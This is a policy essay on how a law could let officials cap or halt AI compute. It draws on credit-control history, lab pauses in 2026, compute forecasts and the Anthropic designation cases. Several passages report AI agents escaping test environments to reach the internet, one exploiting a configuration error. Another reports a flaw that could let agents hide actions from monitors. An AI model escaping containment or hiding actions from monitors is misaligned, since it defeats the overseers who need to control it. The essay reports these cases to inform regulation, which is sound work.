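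A compute statute should therefore give the court a deadline for its decision as well as for its schedule. How closely judges should examine the evidence is harder to settle. The D.C. Circuit refused to substitute its own view of policy for the EPA's and upheld the agency's choice of years because it had given sensible reasons. One argument for similar restraint is that judges know little about AI models. But the president can now dismiss the officials who issue the orders, which leaves the courts as the main independent check and is a reason for them to look more closely. A court could appoint its own technical expert and decide whether the facts in the finding are true, while leaving the choice of remedy to the official.

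### How an order ends

The Credit Control Act did not say when controls should stop. By late April 1980 the Federal Reserve knew that spending was falling, but some of its policymakers feared that a large drop in interest rates would look like giving up the fight against inflation. The Federal Reserve dropped the surcharge on 7 May, halved the deposit requirements on 22 May and announced the end of the programme on 3 July. Borrowing recovered as soon as the controls ended, and the main bank lending rate rose from 11 per cent in July to 21.5 per cent in December. These later figures do not support the claim in the White House statement, published by The American Presidency Project, that the controls had "accomplished their purpose".

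An official who has to judge whether an order has succeeded will be tempted to keep it too long or to claim success too soon. A test that somebody else can check works better. For example, an order might end when an outside evaluator confirms that a model can no longer reach the internet from its test environment. The order should state the test so that the company knows what to fix. If passing the test would take months, the official could relax the limits in stages, as the Federal Reserve did.

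Carter kept the power to impose credit controls again, but Congress was already moving to end it. The Senate voted 43 to 40 to repeal the Act, and negotiators from the two chambers set it to expire on 30 June 1982. Carter signed the bill in December 1980, though he called the repeal "highly unwise". Bills in 1982 and 1983 to revive the power died in committee.

### Where the safeguards conflict

Requiring a hearing before an order delays action. If an official had needed to wait ten days for a hearing during the July attack on Hugging Face, any order would have come too late. But people who know a business can spot mistakes quickly. Retailers saw at once that the Federal Reserve had ignored seasonal changes in their sales when it measured credit growth from 14 March, and the Fed corrected the mistake within three weeks. If the first order lapses after a week, officials can act at once, and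 a mistake does limited damage before the company is heard.

There is a good case for secrecy when an announcement would make the danger worse. After one of Carter's officials publicly endorsed credit controls in 1978, a White House aide warned that companies would rush to borrow before the controls took effect. The EPA similarly worried that companies might stockpile refrigerants to increase their allowances. A laboratory that expected a cap on computing could start a large run early. Publishing the details of a software flaw could also help attackers.

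The argument for making reasons public is that people obey rules better when they understand them. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas sent banks *Circular No. 80-49* (1980) the day after Carter's announcement and promised further instructions. The Federal Reserve issued nine press releases over eight weeks to answer questions. Secret reasons also make it hard to tell a safety order from a political one, as the June directive to Anthropic showed. In most cases the government could immediately publish the order, how long it lasts and the general nature of the danger, and give the sensitive details only to the company, the court and a committee of Congress.

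The case for creating an emergency power before anyone needs it is stronger for AI than it was for credit. Senator Jesse Helms argued in 1980 that a standby power puts pressure on presidents to "do something" even when it is the wrong thing. A supporter of credit controls compared the power to a spare tyre, which no sensible driver would throw away. Helms had the better argument on credit, because the Federal Reserve had other tools against inflation and Congress had time to act. But an AI incident could spread in hours, and existing statutes are poorly suited to dealing with one. Requiring Congress to renew the power every few years would answer part of Helms's objection.

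### A drafter's checklist

- State expressly that the official may limit computing power, and list the inspection powers needed to enforce the limit.
- Require a finding that connects the danger to a particular model or activity, and cover systems that escape from tests.
- Require dated evidence, and demand stronger proof for longer orders.
- Make the order name what must stop, and make the official explain why a milder step would fail.
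- Let an order without a hearing last no more than about a week.
- End every later order after 30 to 90 days, and require a new finding for each renewal.
- After one or two renewals, let only Congress extend the order, with a guaranteed vote.
- Give the court a deadline, the full evidence and power to decide whether the facts are true.
- Publish the order at once, and the full reasons as soon as it is safe.
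- Write into each order a test for ending it that an outsider can check.
- If the limit is an industry-wide total, set the schedule and the rule for dividing it in the statute, use baseline years before the bill's introduction, and cap each training run.
- Give the power itself an expiry date.

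## Would a throttle slow AI, and what could go wrong?

No government has capped the compute of a leading American laboratory, so any estimate of a cap's effects is a forecast. The closest precedents are laboratories' voluntary pauses in 2026 and the export controls on chips for China.

### The laboratories' own pauses

After the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, the company soon restored a restricted way to run code, then reviewed each type of work separately. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release.

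OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold for longer. It also held back much of the work on Astra, an upcoming model it thought might have critical cyberattack skills. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports. According to OpenAI's later post *Path to Astra*, the large run restarted on 28 August.

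In September, OpenAI suspended training of its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after it had stopped, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company announced the restart on 23 October.

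Before training resumed, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments. Some broke out of isolation, moved between systems and reached the live internet, exposing previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI repaired the flaws and barred internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, had found further weaknesses in an earlier review. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told the groups that it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the groups had not verified this.

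Over the summer, Anthropic also halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks, according to its 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

The pauses show that a laboratory can stop one activity and continue others, so an order limited to one kind of training is practical. They don't show how much such an order would slow AI. OpenAI mentions "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no figures, and nobody outside the company knows what it would have finished without the pauses.

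Stopping an activity may also do little to reduce a laboratory's total computing, because the laboratory can redirect the compute to other work. OpenAI gave safety work priority when moving to its new secure environments. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was also putting more compute into understanding how its systems reason and act. A regulator may want this kind of redirection, even if it doesn't reduce total computing.

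OpenAI also decided for itself when it was safe to restart. The September escape came weeks after the company had used the August pause to strengthen the same kind of defences. If an order had kept the pause in place until an outside evaluator checked the repairs, the pause might have lasted longer and the evaluator might have found more problems.

### How much of the pace comes from compute?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by how long a skilled person would need to do the software tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. This "time horizon" doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while developers' research compute also grew exponentially. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) ask how slower compute growth would affect the time horizon.

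In this model, a developer uses some compute to train models and some to run experiments that improve training methods. The time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of those methods. After a period of adjustment, efficiency grows at a fixed multiple of the growth rate of experimental compute. If both kinds of compute grow at half the rate, so does the time horizon, and a doubling that took seven months takes fourteen.

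Whitfill and colleagues tested part of this on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families of models. Models within each family share training methods but differ in training compute. The researchers measured how steeply the time horizon rose with training compute for each family on each benchmark. A single slope explained about 91 per cent of the variation that remained after they allowed for differences in starting level. However, the gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models, the test covered only two families, and the researchers do not call the evidence decisive.

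They then applied the model to OpenAI's own spending projections, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. Models would then complete month-long tasks 50 per cent of the time in 2033 instead of 2029. At an 80 per cent success rate, the delay would be seven years. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published two months after the forecast, shows faster growth since 2024, so all these dates may be too late even if the link between compute and progress is right.

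A cap on the size of training runs would have a weaker effect than a general slowdown, because it would not limit experiments. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that training methods become about 3.5 times as efficient each year, while compute for the largest runs has been growing about fivefold. If a cap held the largest runs at a constant size and experiments continued as before, growth in their model would continue at about 44 per cent of its previous rate, and the doubling time would rise from seven months to 16. A laboratory could shorten the doubling time by using the compute it saved for more experiments.

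The model's main weakness is its assumption that compute, rather than researchers' labour, limits the discovery of better methods. If AI systems took over much of that labour, progress might speed up without additional compute. A similar possibility led Amodei to call for slower development. But AI systems doing research would need chips to run on, so a limit on inference would still slow them, while a limit on large training runs might not.

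METR's original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), predicted a smaller effect, with limits on compute slowing the growth of time horizons "somewhat" and developers partly compensating by investing more in algorithms. The past growth of compute and time horizons has been measured, but the effect of a slowdown is a forecast, because the data come from years when compute grew steadily.

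### Evidence from chip controls

American controls on chip exports to China, in place since October 2022, are the longest-running test of an official limit on AI compute. The best-known case is DeepSeek, which reported training its December 2024 model, V3, on 2,048 Nvidia H800s. Nvidia designed the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips, to comply with the first export rules. The final training run took about 2.8 million chip-hours, or $5.6 million at $2 per chip-hour.

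The Chinese developer DeepSeek built a strong model despite the controls, which may even have encouraged it to find more efficient methods. But its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money, which suggests that DeepSeek would have done more with better access to those chips.

Neither fact shows how much the controls delayed Chinese developers. Some bought chips before new rules took effect, and others rented computing abroad or obtained smuggled chips. There is also no comparison group of similar Chinese developers with unrestricted access to chips.

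### Would a national limit help rivals abroad?

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objects that a limit would restrain only American companies. "American law does not govern Chinese systems or global systems," he says in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*. The article compares AI to commercial drones, which China came to dominate while American companies waited years for approvals. The comparison is imperfect, because China also had a large electronics industry that could build drones cheaply, but Thierer is right that a US order would not bind Chinese laboratories.

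How much this matters depends on how long a rival would need to catch up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower has less to learn from it as the gap narrows, so catching up takes 12 months in Gan's example.

The 12-month figure is an assumption that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, adjusting the model to match. The argument gives a reason to think that a leader who pauses stays ahead for longer than its lead alone would suggest, but it doesn't establish how much longer.

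In the same example, a follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months. Chip controls on the follower could therefore give the leader more time for a domestic pause. Gan also finds that some domestic rules could increase the danger worldwide. If a country slows down late in the development of very capable AI and its rival does not, the rival may catch up when both have dangerous systems.

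A 90-day order against one AI model would use only part of a 12-month margin. An industry-wide limit lasting years would probably need an agreement with China. In Gan's model, even an agreement becomes harder to maintain over time, because chips keep accumulating during a pause. The longer the pause, the faster a country that secretly resumed development could advance, and the less time the other would have to respond. In the main example, the follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months to 5.7 after two years of pause, and cooperation stops being worthwhile after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this period to nearly 32 months, while doubling it prevents an agreement from the start.

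### What happens when a limit ends?

A laboratory that kept buying chips during a halt would restart with more compute than it had before. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that, for a given level of AI capability, research speed rises with the square root of compute, so four times the compute makes research twice as fast.

The table applies these assumptions to 18 months of full-speed development. It shows how much later that development would end if a government halted capability research but let laboratories keep buying chips.

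| Length of halt | When it begins | Compute at restart, compared with the start of the halt | Delay to the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | At once | 1.4 times | 1.1 months |
| 3 months | After 15 months | 1.4 times | 2.6 months |
| 12 months | At once | 4 times | 5.2 months |
| 12 months | After 15 months | 4 times | 10.6 months |

An early halt of a year would delay the end by only about five months, because the laboratory would make up the rest with its extra chips. A late halt would cause a longer delay because less work would remain for the extra chips to speed up. The table leaves out new ideas that researchers might develop during the halt, which could make the catch-up even faster.

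A legislature could reduce the jump by also limiting chip purchases, or by letting a laboratory return to full speed in stages. If compute stayed at the same level during the halt and then grew as before, the delay would equal the length of the halt.

Even a short delay could help if laboratories used it well. Gan assumes that a year of safety research at the usual rate cuts the danger at every later level of capability by nearly two-thirds. That figure comes from fitting the model to a scenario, and nobody has measured it. OpenAI's red-teaming is more concrete evidence that a pause of days or weeks can uncover faults, though it can't show how many disasters were prevented by finding them.

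### Would companies do only the minimum?

Thierer also argues that a federal rule would create a "lowest common denominator regulatory standard", which companies would meet instead of competing to be safer. He thinks it very unlikely that the government could use a kill switch quickly enough to stop a cyberattack.

The July attack supports his point about speed. Homeland Security could not have sent an order to the right company until OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents, and by then Hugging Face had stopped the attack. OpenAI now aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects worrying behaviour. If staff cannot rule out a serious breach within another 30 minutes, it expects them to pause the work. A cabinet secretary is unlikely to act within an hour. A government order would be more useful for keeping a system off after the company has stopped it, or for stopping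 one the company wants to keep running.

The same events weaken his argument about competition. Before July, OpenAI did not apply its monitoring to all the training and inference in which models used tools. It has since extended the monitoring, which it estimates uses roughly 20 per cent as much compute as the inference being monitored. For $100 million of monitored inference, that is $20 million that a less careful competitor could spend on something else. A legal minimum for monitoring would remove that advantage, at least among companies under the same law.

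Thierer's warning still matters for how a minimum is written. A rule that requires only an off switch might lead a company to build the switch and neglect the monitoring needed to know when to use it. Regular drills and tests by outsiders would make that harder.

### Would the rules protect the largest firms?

Compliance often costs a small firm a larger share of its revenue than it costs a large firm. If off switches, records and inspections cost $10 million a year, a company with $500 million in revenue would spend 2 per cent of it on compliance, while one with $10 billion would spend 0.1 per cent.

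The AI Kill Switch Act's $500 million revenue test protects start-ups, but a company growing past that threshold would face the whole cost of compliance at once. Congress could make the increase more gradual by phasing in the duties.

A cap on the largest training runs might help smaller companies catch up by holding back the leaders. Dividing a fixed amount of compute according to past use would instead favour the leaders, as market-share allowances do for established refrigerant companies. No such limit on AI is in force, so there are no market data to show which effect would be stronger.

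### Could officials use the power for politics?

Thierer calls a government kill switch over information technology "an extraordinarily dangerous capability if it's abused". The strongest recent evidence for this fear is how the government treated Anthropic in the months before the Fable order.

The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, wanted Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its Claude Gov model, but Anthropic's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Mondaq's *Anthropic Prevails On Claims In The Northern District Of California* reports that in February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk if it refused. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply the model without restrictions.

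Amodei publicly refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the designation and told defence contractors to stop doing business with the company, even on work unrelated to the military. The department formally designated Anthropic in early March under two procurement statutes, and the company challenged the designations in separate courts (Anthropic, 2026).

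In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked one designation on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's record "slim". The government's justification for three actions was a four-page memorandum written after two of them. According to National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026), the memorandum relied on a claim that Anthropic kept backdoor access to its models after delivery, and the government later abandoned that claim.

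Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company notice and a hearing. She also held that the designation went beyond what the statute allows. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026), Lin thought Anthropic could have "readily dispelled" the department's technical misunderstanding if given a chance to reply.

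Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its technology. That uncertainty is a good reason to choose another supplier, but a much weaker reason to forbid contractors to use Claude for work unrelated to defence.

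In the other case, the D.C. Circuit took a view closer to Thayer's. On 25 September it upheld the designation under the second statute by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from performing national-security tasks. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the statute depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The court also rejected Anthropic's free-speech and due-process claims, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

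The second designation therefore remains in force. The Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work, though the ruling does not exclude Anthropic from the whole federal government. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending two days later, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would grant it, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed panels that had sided with the executive.

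Neither designation limited Anthropic's compute, but the dispute shows how much a statute's definition of risk matters. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) describes the appeals court's reading as broad enough to cover domestic companies whose restrictions conflict with what the government wants. An equally broad definition in a compute statute could let an official halt a critic's training run and give a technical reason that a court would accept.

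Quick access to a judge also mattered. Lin blocked the first designation 27 days after the February directives. Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order can last 45 days before an ordinary legal challenge can begin, so a company might still have been waiting after 27 days. A company facing retaliation would need an exception to that wait for claims that an order punishes its speech.

Supporters can point out that officials did all this under existing procurement laws, so refusing to create a compute power would not prevent political abuse. But a compute order could do more damage than a lost government contract, because it could stop a company from building its next product for any customer.

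### Why not rely on voluntary restraint?

Supporters of a statutory power reply to Speaker Johnson that competition deters companies from slowing down on their own. A company that pauses alone loses customers and researchers to its rivals, and someone else may still build the dangerous model.

Anthropic, which had made caution part of its public identity, had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped that pledge in a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic thus decided that a promise to stop could not be unconditional while others continued.

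The summer's pauses show that voluntary restraint can succeed, since OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped valuable work without an order. But they did so after serious incidents, on terms they set themselves, and for weeks at most in the case of frontier training. The pauses are weak evidence that a company would give up a year's progress because of a danger that had not yet caused harm.

A law would solve the competition problem only if it applied to competitors too. A FRONTIER Act order against one developer would leave its American rivals free to continue training. An industry-wide ceiling would treat all developers alike, but it would slow companies whose models had given no cause for concern.
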